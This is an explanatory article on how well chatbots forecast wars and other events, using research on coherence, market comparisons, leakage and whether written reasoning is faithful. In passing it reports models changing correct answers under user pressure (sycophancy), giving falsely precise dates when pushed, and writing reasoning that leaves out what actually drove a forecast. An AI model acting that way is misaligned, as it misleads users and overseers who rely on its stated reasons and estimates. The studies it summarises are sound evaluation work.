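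| Chance of A times chance of B given A equals chance of both | Talks fail, then a strike | 41% | 66% |

The rules in the third and fourth rows are inequalities, which a range of answers can satisfy, while the other three rules require an exact match. The lower failure rates in those two rows therefore don't mean that o1-mini understood those rules better.

For some rules, the forecasters that broke them less were also more accurate. On the rule in the last row, the correlation between incoherence and the Brier score was 0.92 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 for questions from news articles. For an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 for the forecasting sites and −0.36 for the news articles, so that check is a poor guide to accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited range of models, and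 they concede that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more coherent and more accurate. They also tried to improve accuracy with a program that asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers until they agreed. The answers became more coherent on the rules the program enforced, but not reliably more accurate.

Newer models do well on a related test, at least when they get all the evidence. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models short sets of records, for example on how often a source's past reports had proved right. In separate queries, he asked for the chance that a claim was true, the chance that the source was careful, and the chance that the claim was true if the source was careful or careless. As in the example of the talks, the other answers together imply an answer to the first question. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the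 implied ones by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Some smaller, faster models did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was equivalent to about nine points for an answer near 50%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's to between six and seven.

When the records stated every probability in figures, all seven models were almost exact on the simpler puzzles, though some still had gaps where a claim combined several smaller ones. The gaps grew when the records used phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful", and were widest for Haiku and Gemini when the claim also combined several smaller ones. News about a war is much more like these vaguer records. Longer reasoning didn't help. The best two models wrote 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while the others wrote between 1,100 and 16,900. When a model's two routes to the same number disagreed widely, its direct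 answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as when they agreed. Potash notes that this is partly inevitable, because two very different answers can't both be close to the truth. Even so, the disagreement lets a user spot doubtful answers without knowing the outcome.

Recent evidence suggests that chatbots are less consistent when asked about an event and its opposite. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) wrote 60 scenarios from areas such as study, business and health, and asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure. GPT-5.4's two answers added up to 110% on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 92%. Cho and Koshiyama call the first optimism and the second pessimism, but it is impossible to tell from a sum of 110% which answer is too high. The discrepancy disappeared in every model when a scenario stated the success rate outright, so it seems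 to arise when a model has to come up with a probability itself, as it does for a war.

### Combinations and split branches

Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 study, the source of the Istanbul experiment on Poland, is better known for a puzzle about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

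The puzzle is so famous that it probably appears many times in a language model's training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) shows that a correct answer can be poor evidence that a system follows the underlying rule. It covers Jev, a system that chooses between options and gives each one a probability. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of a task of this kind. In an edited version that tests the same rule, it chose wrongly in all 500 runs and gave the correct answer an average probability of less than 3%. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a trivial version of the puzzle, which states that Linda is active in the feminist movement and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or an active feminist. The paper prints the solution given by OpenAI's o1 as an example of "reasoning delirium".

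Less famous questions better show how common the error is. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on 50 combinations, and each model rated the combination above one of its parts in at most 10% of cases. In Potash's test, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers about combined claims tended to be too high compared with its own figures for the branches, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be too low. On this evidence, recent models seldom rate a detailed war scenario as more likely than a vague one, though readers can still make that mistake themselves.

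Splitting a branch may distort the numbers more. The typical finding of Tversky and Koehler's (1994) support theory, according to *Decision Principles to justify Carnap's Updating Method* (2013), is that people's estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and the surplus grows with the number of parts. But according to *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009), people's estimate for an event goes down if its description singles out one unlikely part and lumps the rest together. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people tend to start from an equal share for each branch on a list and adjust too little. Someone estimating the chances of three kinds of war and one kind of peace would therefore tend to start from 75% for war, regardless of the evidence.

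Language models have shown the same surplus. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 to estimate the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, with each event taken separately and the two in various combinations. One pair was the United States being at war in the Middle East by 2025 and a major terrorist attack on American soil. Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted the estimates in ways that should have given zero. The more the added terms outnumbered the subtracted ones, the further the results were from zero, as with people's estimates.

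A forecaster who pulls every estimate part of the way towards 50% would produce this pattern. Suppose a belief of p is reported as 0.8p + 10%. Beliefs of 20% in an attack at sea and 10% in an attack only on land would be reported as 26% and 18%, which add up to 44%, while the 30% belief in an attack of either kind would be reported as 34%. Each extra branch adds another 10 percentage points to the surplus. An event and its opposite still add up to 100%, because the two pulls cancel out, and *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports the same result for people's estimates. Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation along these lines, though they acknowledge that random noise in each estimate also fits their results. Neither explains why GPT-5.4's estimates of success and failure add up to 110%, so newer models must have at least one other source of error.

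*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) tests what happens when options are split or merged, though in models that make decisions from images rather than in chatbots. The inconsistencies in their probabilities were largest when no option had a high probability. In the biggest model, before any extra training, they averaged 26.5 on the study's scale when the most likely option had less than 50%, and 4.2 when it had at least 90%. If chatbots behave the same way, the number of options listed will matter most in a crisis that could go either way.

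### The same question again

A chatbot can give a different percentage each time it is asked the same question. When Zhu and Griffiths submitted each prompt five times, answers near 50% varied more than answers near 0% or 100%. Larger models' answers varied less.

Rewording adds to the variation. Potash put some of his questions in three forms, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". For the Chinese model GLM 5.3, the mismatch between direct and implied answers was mostly this kind of noise, so asking several times and averaging the answers would reduce it. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, much of the mismatch remained under every wording, so averaging would not remove it. Karkar and Chopra (2025) tested models on real events that happened after their training data ended, and report in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that accuracy also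 depends on wording.

The Iran study includes an accidental test of how rewording a question affects the estimate. Two of its questions for 28 February are about airspace. The first, set after the American and Israeli strikes, was whether "widespread closures" were likely. The second, set after Iran's reply, was whether a "large-scale closure" was likely. Judging by the scores, GPT-5.4's estimate fell from about 75% to about 35%, although the fighting had spread in the meantime. The other four models stayed within ten points of their first answers. "Large-scale closure" may be the stricter condition, and with a single run per question, the drop could also be chance.

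New information should change a forecast, but the size and direction of the change can be odd. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to their scenarios, for example that a company's founder had ten years of industry experience, or had never started a company before. Forecasts made with the favourable sentence differed from those made with the unfavourable one by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Nobody knows what the right difference would be. In another test they strengthened the evidence step by step, which should move the probability steadily in one direction, but the five models they tried moved it the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. Adding an article to the input or removing one could therefore change a forecast of war considerably, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

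Users can also get chatbots to change their answers without giving them new information. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, and a false claim from the user changed between 15% and 34%. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), models adopted a wrong answer 15.0% of the time when users merely repeated it, and slightly less often when users relied on fallacies or emotional appeals. *SWAY* (2026) varied only how firmly the user spoke and found the strongest effects when the user gave orders. None of these experiments used forecasts. The effect on forecasts could be larger, because no known fact can confirm an estimate such as 35% when a user objects to it.

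### Pressing for a date

On 25 February 2026, three days before the war, The Jerusalem Post published an exercise with four chatbots. President Trump had said the previous week that he was giving Tehran 10 to 15 days to make a deal, and the next talks in Geneva were due that Thursday. The newspaper told each chatbot to take all factors into account and "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran", then kept pushing for a narrower answer.

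Claude at first refused to name a date. It said that nobody could know the day yet, not even the decision-makers, and that any date it gave would be made up. It gave the same answer when the newspaper pressed again. In a follow-up, it offered scenarios instead. It gave a 40% to 45% chance to the most likely one, a limited strike on nuclear and military sites followed by a pause and renewed diplomatic pressure. It named early to mid-March as the period of highest risk and, after one more prompt, settled on Saturday 7 or Sunday 8 March.

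Gemini first gave a timeline of possible triggers instead of a date, listing Iran's written response, further diplomacy and the end of Trump's deadline. In a later run with its "deep research" function, it predicted that an attack would begin between the evenings of 4 and 6 March. It also predicted that the bombers would "almost certainly" come at night, when stealth aircraft work best and crews on the ground have more trouble seeing cruise missiles.

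Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, immediately gave 28 February as the date, depending on the outcome of the talks in Geneva. A newer test version gave the same date if the talks brought no breakthrough, with the caveat that it couldn't predict the day with certainty. It listed things that might move the date, including a stopgap deal, an attack by Iran's allies and political resistance in Washington. ChatGPT first gave 1 March, with a period of danger up to 6 March. After a much longer research run, it changed the date to 3 March, citing Trump's deadline, a planned visit to Israel by his secretary of state and the departure of embassy staff from Beirut.

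The Post concluded that the answers became more specific the harder it pushed, although nothing in the real world had become clearer. That fits Claude best. Grok gave a date without any pushing, and Gemini and ChatGPT produced their later answers with different functions that did more research, so the exercise doesn't show whether pressure or extra research made those answers more specific. The Post also applied a different kind of pressure from the sycophancy experiments. It asked for more precision than the evidence could support, rather than making false claims, and all four chatbots eventually gave precise answers.

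The more specific the predicted date, the lower its probability should have been. A strike could also happen on other dates, so a strike on the weekend of 7 March must be less likely than a strike at any time. The Post reports no probability for any of the dates, but "Saturday, March 7" sounds more confident to a reader than "early to mid-March".

The attack did begin on 28 February, which led to claims that Grok had foreseen it.

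### Whether and when

Even when a strike within a month is likely, the chance that it comes on a particular day can be small. Suppose the chance of a strike within 30 days is 60%, and the daily risk stays the same until one happens. The chance of a strike by day d is then 1 − 0.4^(d/30), which gives 3% for the first day and 19% for the first week. The chance that the first strike falls on a given day averages 2%, which is 60% divided by 30. If talks end on a certain day and make a strike then five times as likely as on an average day, the chance for that day is still only 10%, so a forecaster who names it will be wrong nine times out of ten.

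Real prices from the week before the war show much the same pattern. Polymarket offered contracts on a US strike on Iran by many dates, which Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) call a deadline ladder in *Whether Is Not When*. On 21 February, the contract for a strike by 28 February traded at 20%, the one for 31 March at 63% and the one for 31 December at 75%. Traders therefore thought a strike that year was likely, but if there was one, they saw only a 27% chance (20 / 75) that it would come by 28 February. The chance that it would come in March was 43% (63 − 20), or about 1.4% a day. At that rate, the chance for an ordinary weekend in March was just under 3%.

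Fan and colleagues applied this reading to 282 ladders on geopolitical events and found that only about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned when an event would happen, while the rest concerned whether it would. If thousands of people with money at stake know so little about dates, a chatbot that works from the same public news is unlikely to know much more.

The prices were at least consistent with one another. A later deadline was priced more than two points below an earlier one on only 0.6% of the days Fan and colleagues examined, because a trader who notices such a gap can profit from it. Nobody trades against a chatbot's answers, so the user has to check them. One way is to ask for the chance of a strike by several deadlines, each in a fresh conversation. If the chance by 31 March is lower than the chance by 15 March, at least one figure is wrong. If the figures rise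 in order, subtracting each from the next shows how much probability the chatbot gives to each period between deadlines, which is more useful than a single date.

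## How accurate are the probabilities?

The best forecasting systems that companies have built on language models now predict events in the news about as well as the best human forecasters. But these systems do far more work on each question than a chatbot does when someone asks it once, and few of the questions used to test them are about war or diplomacy. There is little evidence on those subjects, and some of it is flawed.

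### Level with the superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a test called ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on their predictions of future events and compares them with superforecasters. The latest results are in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026. If the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is 14% to 16%, so those may still be slightly behind.

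AI models still forecast less accurately than superforecasters, but the gap has narrowed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and extrapolated that it would close in November 2026, give or take about a year.

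ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated figures such as share prices, and "market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. Machines are well suited to looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, so this result is less surprising than success on market questions, which more often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

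The human data is the weakest part of the comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the humans and the newest systems have answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for how hard the questions were, but it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* warns against drawing conclusions from the leaderboard alone.

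### A tournament win

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a forecasting website, and its cup attracted hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship.

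Three of the top five places are harder to attribute to luck than a single win in a field of hundreds. The scoring probably helped the machines, though. It gave points to those who were closest to the truth for longest, which rewards frequent updating, and software can easily update its forecasts every day. The Hindustan Times also notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that a four-month contest can't test forecasts that look years ahead.

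Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) was written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, yet it is cautious about AI forecasting. He thinks AI systems are now close to human performance, but he calls the tournament results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He also reports that the systems sometimes misapply probability or are overconfident in their reasoning.

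### What a chatbot leaves out

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, fetches recent articles and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final number. A person who types "How likely is a war with Iran?" into a chatbot may get a web search, but usually not the other steps.

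In February 2026, Metaculus launched a benchmark called FutureEval, which has one leaderboard for models that all receive the same standard prompt and separate tournaments for bots built by developers. At the launch, Metaculus (2026) reported that humans were still ahead. It projected that models would overtake the site's ordinary users, taken as a crowd, by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. A graph from May, discussed in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, showed the models approaching the crowd but still far behind the professionals.

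In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander estimates that models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems and will match top humans by the end of the year. This is a commentator's guess, but it fits the two sets of results. He also reports that about a year earlier, the institute behind ForecastBench tested AIs on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. This matters for scenario trees because every branch after the first is a conditional forecast.

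### Against the market

Prediction markets are a high standard because traders lose money when they are wrong. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with prices on Kalshi, using a test called Prophet Arena. A search program collected news about each event, and every model received the same articles and the latest prices. On 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006.

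This tie makes GPT-5 look better than it was, because a program that copied the price from its input would also have scored 0.187. GPT-5's own contribution was slight at most. Someone who followed its forecasts and put a dollar on each contract would have lost about 6 cents per dollar on average.

The models did best against the market far ahead of an event, when several of them beat it. As the outcome approached, traders reacted to news faster and overtook them, so Yang and colleagues excluded forecasts from the last three hours. It's hard to say whether the same pattern holds for wars, because 76% of the events in the test were about sport and 7% about politics. If it does, a chatbot's estimate will compare worst with market prices when a strike is imminent.

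A smaller test on Kalshi questions had much worse results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions and found all of them overconfident. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between the probability a model assigns and how often the model is right. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest error, 12 percentage points, while GPT-5.2 with its longest reasoning setting had an error of nearly 40. Only one of the five models did better than a forecaster who gave every question the base rate.

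The five models highlighted in Prophet Arena had calibration errors of between 4 and 7 points. Those models were given the market price, which probably explains much of the difference.

### With only the question to go on

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026), Li, Li and Cong (not the team that studied the Iran war) tested how well six models estimate probabilities without news or prices. They drew 3,000 questions from the more than 600,000 that Polymarket had resolved, gave the models only the wording of each question, and asked for a probability. About half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024. The other half resolved on or after 30 June 2025, too late for most of the models to have learned the answers in training.

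On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that turned out "yes", would have scored 0.216. So reading the questions improved the score by only 11% to 15%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because nobody knows the exact share in advance, but knowing it gives only a small advantage.

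Newer models did no better. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009, which is more than chance would easily explain. The larger of two versions of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 did about as well as the constant forecast, and the smaller did worse. All six models are now old, and they worked under a handicap that most users don't impose. The study is therefore best read as evidence that a model's training alone contributes little to a forecast.

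### War and diplomacy alone

ForecastBench uses figures from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, but its headline results combine conflict with all its other topics. Li, Li and Cong give separate scores for geopolitics.

| Model | Geopolitics | All later questions | Geopolitics questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.102 | 0.183 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.138 | 0.189 | 28 |
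| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.143 | 0.210 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.147 | 0.186 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.149 | 0.234 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.229 | 0.192 | 34 |

This table is weak evidence that Opus 4.1 is an excellent geopolitical forecaster and that its successor is a poor one. A model that gives a 95% chance to an event that doesn't happen adds 0.90 to its total squared error. The gap between the two Opus models is 0.127 per question over 34 questions, or about 4.3 in total, so about five such mistakes would account for all of it. If several of the questions concerned the same crisis, one misreading could produce all five. The small Qwen model's results are another reason for caution, since it did worse than a constant forecast overall and yet nearly matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on geopolitics.

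The scores also don't show whether the models are good at geopolitics in general, because Li, Li and Cong don't report how a constant forecast (the same probability for every question) would have scored on geopolitics alone. If a share x of the events happen, a constant forecast of x scores x(1 − x). Dramatic events usually don't happen, so suppose that only 10% of the geopolitics questions turned out "yes". A constant forecast of 10% would then have scored 0.09, better than all six models. If 30% had turned out "yes", a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, worse than five of them.

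### The scores from the Iran war

The study of five models during the first week of the Iran war is the only one here about a single conflict, and its models did receive news. On the score that Li and colleagues used, one minus the gap between probability and outcome, the models averaged 0.72 over the 42 questions. They averaged 0.79 on questions about economic effects, 0.74 on the outbreak of the war, and 0.67 each on escalation thresholds and political signalling.

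An average of 0.72 reflects how confident the models were as well as how often they were right, so it does not mean that they were right 72% of the time. A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would score 0.50, and one who was always certain and was right on 72% of the questions would score 0.72.

The measure also rewards exaggeration. Suppose an event has a true chance q, and a forecaster states p. The event happens with probability q, leaving a gap of 1 − p, and otherwise the gap is p. The expected gap is therefore

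q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

This is a straight line in p, so it is always lowest at 0% or 100%. The best answer is 100% if q is above one half and 0% if q is below it. A forecaster who correctly believes that a strike has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.58 for saying so and a better score, 0.70, for claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, answering 70% would do better. Li and colleagues warn that assertive answers can inflate the scores, so they advise against ranking the models.

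Because they publish a score for every question, anyone can square the errors and obtain Brier scores.

| Model | Study's score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

The order at the top changes slightly, but GPT-5.4 stays last, so its low score isn't only a penalty for caution. The differences between subjects also remain. The Brier score is about 0.09 for economic effects and for the outbreak, 0.16 for political signalling and 0.18 for escalation thresholds. Judging by the scores, roughly half the events happened or slightly more, so giving every event the same probability would have scored close to 0.25. All five models did better.

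The models' clearest failure was on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. After strikes damaged the Natanz nuclear site, the researchers asked whether Iran was likely to withdraw from its non-proliferation commitments. Iran had not withdrawn when they wrote the paper, but the scores imply that the models had put the probability between 66% and 95%. The 66% was Claude's, although Claude wrote that a formal withdrawal was unlikely in the near term. Its figure may include lesser steps, or the two researchers who extracted the probabilities by hand may have read its answer differently from how a user would.

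Li and colleagues attribute the better economic scores to the clear chains of cause and effect in energy markets. A simpler explanation is that the questions were easier. After Qatar had halted its gas production, one question was whether gas prices were likely to rise significantly. The study has no scores from people or markets on the same questions, so it can't separate a model's skill from the difficulty of the subject.

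The questions also had no deadlines, but the researchers judged the outcomes by what had happened by the time they wrote the paper, at least a week later. A model that gave a high probability to something that did not happen until May would therefore have received a low score for it.

### When the answer leaks in

A model with access to the outcome can look like an excellent forecaster. Information from after the forecast date can reach it through its training data or through the articles in its input, and researchers call both leakage. Li and colleagues chose an ongoing war partly because of two earlier warnings. Paleka and colleagues had identified leakage as a persistent problem, including in tests of geopolitical forecasting, in a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of evaluating such forecasters. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) had examined the obvious remedy, telling a model to pretend it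 doesn't know what happened after a certain date, and found that this doesn't reliably reproduce real ignorance. So if someone asks a chatbot today to imagine that it is 27 February 2026 and to estimate the chance of a strike on Iran, the answer is little evidence of its ability to forecast.

Testing only on events after the training cutoff should solve the first half of the problem, but it is easy to get wrong. Li, Li and Cong treat every question that resolved from 30 June 2025 as new to the Claude models, yet they list Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff as January 2026. By their count, 480 questions resolved after Sonnet 4.5's cutoff but before Sonnet 4.6's. That is about 42% of the supposedly new questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered. Surprisingly, this overlap didn't help Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.189, compared with 0.186 for Sonnet 4.5.

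Most of these questions were probably too obscure for the models to have memorized. On questions that resolved before 2025, all four Claude models did at least as well on the heavily traded ones as on the lightly traded ones, but on later questions they did worse on the heavily traded ones. Li, Li and Cong take this as a sign that models memorize prominent events and that new ones are hard to forecast. Wars are among the most prominent events, so tests on past wars are especially prone to leakage.

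Leakage through search is harder to prevent. To test a system on past events, researchers need it to search the web as it was on a given day, but pages change and search engines sometimes misdate them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, discusses AIA Forecaster, a purpose-built system from 2025. On questions from two past rounds of ForecastBench, it scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results.

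Even a leak rate that low can matter, because a forecast draws on many search results. If the system read ten results per question and the leaks fell at random, about 15% of the questions would have had at least one leak. If leaks had halved the error on those questions, the average score would have improved by about 0.008, more than twice the system's lead. These figures are invented, and real leaks probably cluster in fewer questions, but the example shows that a small amount of leakage can decide a close contest. The developers also ran a live test on 64 markets, where nothing could leak, but they concede that 64 is too few to show whether the system or the market is more accurate.

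### A likely leak in the Iran study

The study of the Iran war seems to have had a leak of this kind. The input for 28 February should have contained only articles from before the first strikes. But Claude's answer about retaliation, mentioned earlier, includes Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment on 3 March and Iran's missile strikes on American bases. Another of Claude's answers for that date, which the researchers quote as an example of good reasoning about a new leader's incentives, also refers to the appointment.

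Claude can't have learned this in training if its cutoff was in January. A more likely source is an article that its publisher updated after the listed publication date. News sites often do this during a war, and the researchers' software sorted articles by that date. Claude describes its articles as running only to late February and cites Fox News as its source for the strikes on the bases, which would fit this explanation. But the other four models supposedly received identical input, and their printed answers to the same question treat an attack on Iran as still only a possibility. Either they overlooked such major news or Claude's input was different. The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

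Its effect on the scores appears to be small. Claude's 95% for retaliation was the highest of the five models, but over all five questions at that point in the timeline it averaged 0.81, the same as Gemini and less than Qwen. Claude's answers about the first day are still poor evidence of foresight, because the text it was reading already described some of the events it was predicting.

### What raises accuracy

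**Retrieval.** Yang and colleagues had models forecast a sample of 100 events using news and market prices, only one of these, or neither. The models did best with both and worst with neither. Retrieval supplies current news, and it can also correct a model's memory of the past. When the researchers asked about old Kalshi events, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout claimed to recognise some in every category, but almost everything they recalled about politics was wrong. GPT-5 was right about all the political events it claimed to recall. So when a chatbot calculates a base rate from precedents it remembers, some of those precedents may never have happened.

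Averaging several forecasts gives a lower squared error, on average, than picking one of them at random. Suppose three runs of a chatbot give an event 60%, 75% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.0625 and 0.01, which average 0.0775. The mean forecast, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625. The difference, 0.015, is the variance of the three forecasts. This is true for any set of forecasts, whether or not the event happens, so the more the runs disagree, the more a user gains by averaging them.

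Averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share. On the later Polymarket questions, the errors of two Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a Claude model and a Qwen model. Averaging therefore works better with models from different companies, and the best systems combine them. An older study that Li, Li and Cong cite found that a group of 12 models could rival a human crowd, although it tested them on only 31 questions.

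**Recalibration.** If events that a model rates 95% likely happen only 80% of the time, a program can learn this from past forecasts and change future answers of 95% to 80%. The Good Judgment Project pushed its crowd's average away from 50%, but an overconfident model's forecasts should be moved toward 50%. The formula that Martin applies to the project's data turns 95% into 81% when the exponent is 0.5 instead of 1.5.

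How much recalibration can help depends on the model. Li, Li and Cong split the Brier score of Claude Opus on the later questions into parts, and poor calibration accounts for 0.012 of its 0.193. Perfect recalibration could therefore have lowered the score only to about 0.181. The rest of the error comes from the difficulty of the questions and the model's limited ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which recalibration can't fix. Recalibration could have helped the overconfident GPT-5.2 in Nel's test much more, because an average gap of nearly 40 points adds at least 0.16 to a Brier score (0.395²).

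**Practice on resolved questions.** Developers can train a model on questions with known answers, or use those questions to improve its instructions. According to the Hindustan Times, forecasting startups give their systems snapshots of old data, see how a different instruction or source would have changed the forecast, and repeat this as often as they like. Human forecasters can't practise this way because they can't forget an outcome. Li, Li and Cong's summary of earlier work says that training on Polymarket questions narrowed the gap to superforecasters but didn't close it. Leakage is a danger here too. If the snapshots contain later news, the developer will end up choosing the instructions that best help the model find the answer in the articles.

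It is hard to tell which of these methods matters most in the winning systems because companies keep the details private. Expensive extras may matter less than expected. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the bot that won the Metaculus Cup, where it beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

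## Does the written reasoning show what produced the number?

Nobody can score a forecast of war until the war begins or the deadline passes, so readers tend to judge it by the reasons given. Chatbots give plenty of reasons, many of them sensible, but these may not be what produced the number. For example, a model could arrive at 70% because an article quotes an analyst who said 70%, then explain its estimate in terms of deterrence.

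Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer, even if the forecast is bad. Suppose a model gives a strike a 90% chance because of a rumour. If the reasoning mentions the rumour, the reader can look into it, but if it discusses aircraft carriers instead, the reader will check those and miss the rumour.

### Changing the evidence

Readers can't tell from the written reasoning alone whether it produced the answer, because an invented reason can look just like a real one. Researchers therefore change one piece of the input and see whether the answer and the reasoning change together.

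Suppose a chatbot is given ten articles about a crisis and estimates a 60% chance of a strike. Someone removes the article about progress in the talks, runs the question many times, and gets 75% on average. If the original reasoning cited the talks as grounds for restraint and the new reasoning doesn't, the reasoning reflected the article's effect on the estimate. If both versions discuss only troop movements, the article influenced the forecast without appearing in the reasoning. The reasoning can also emphasize the talks even though the estimate stays at 60% without the article. That result is harder to interpret, since another article may have reported the same progress.

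Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran this kind of test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built for forecasting. The company Eternis made it by further training a small open model from the Qwen family on forecasting questions with known answers. ("8B" stands for 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.) The researchers are from Eternis and Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the insides of models, so both companies have an interest in the results. Goodfire's AI agents ran the experiments with human feedback, and the researchers reviewed the work.

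Most of the questions were about subjects other than war, and they called for a short answer rather than a yes or no. One asked which court would hold the first hearing of a rapper facing a terror charge. The model usually received five news articles, wrote out its reasoning, and gave its answer and the probability that it was right.

### One article fewer

For 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time and ran each version three times. This gave 1,303 comparisons between a full set of articles and a set with one missing. In 460 of them, the average stated probability moved by more than five percentage points.

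The researchers measured changes in the reasoning with software that compares texts by their words and sequences of characters. Because two runs of the same prompt produce different wording, they first measured how much the reasoning varied between such runs. In 107 of the 460 comparisons (23%), removing the article changed the forecast but changed the reasoning no more than rerunning the same prompt did.

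Across all the comparisons, the rank correlation between the change in probability and the change in the written reasoning was 0.215, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that larger changes in probability always came with larger changes in the reasoning. So the size of a change in the reasoning was a poor guide to how much an article affected the forecast.

The 23% is a rough figure that could be too high or too low. It may be too high because some of the shifts in the forecast were probably due to chance. Each average rests on only three runs, at a setting that lets the answers vary a lot. If the stated probability varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, chance alone would produce about 460 shifts of more than five points in 1,303 comparisons. In those cases the article didn't influence the forecast, so there was no influence to mention in the reasoning. Sarfati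 and colleagues say they aimed to check for this kind of noise, but they give no figure for it.

The 23% may also be too low. If removing an article has no effect on the reasoning, the measured change will still be slightly above the noise level about half the time, so the true share of unchanged reasoning could be as high as 46%. The researchers also renumbered the remaining articles, so a mention of "Article 4" could become "Article 3" and count as a change.

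Another problem is that the software compares wording, not meaning, so it counts replacing "likely" with "unlikely" as a small change and paraphrasing the same argument as a large one. The measure of the forecast has a similar weakness. If the model switches its answer from one court to another and is 50% sure both times, the stated probability stays the same even though the forecast has changed.

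### A fabricated article

In a second experiment, the researchers added evidence instead of removing it. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and they added each article to the model's sources. Claude then judged whether the model's reasoning cited the misleading article.

| | Reasoning mentions the fake | Reasoning doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast follows the fake | 81.2% | 2.5% |
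| Forecast resists the fake | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The model almost always mentioned the fake article and almost always treated it as real. Only 12 questions had a forecast that followed the article with no mention of it. This count favors the model, because a question counted as a mention if any one of its three runs cited the article. Of the individual runs that followed the article, 3.8% didn't mention it.

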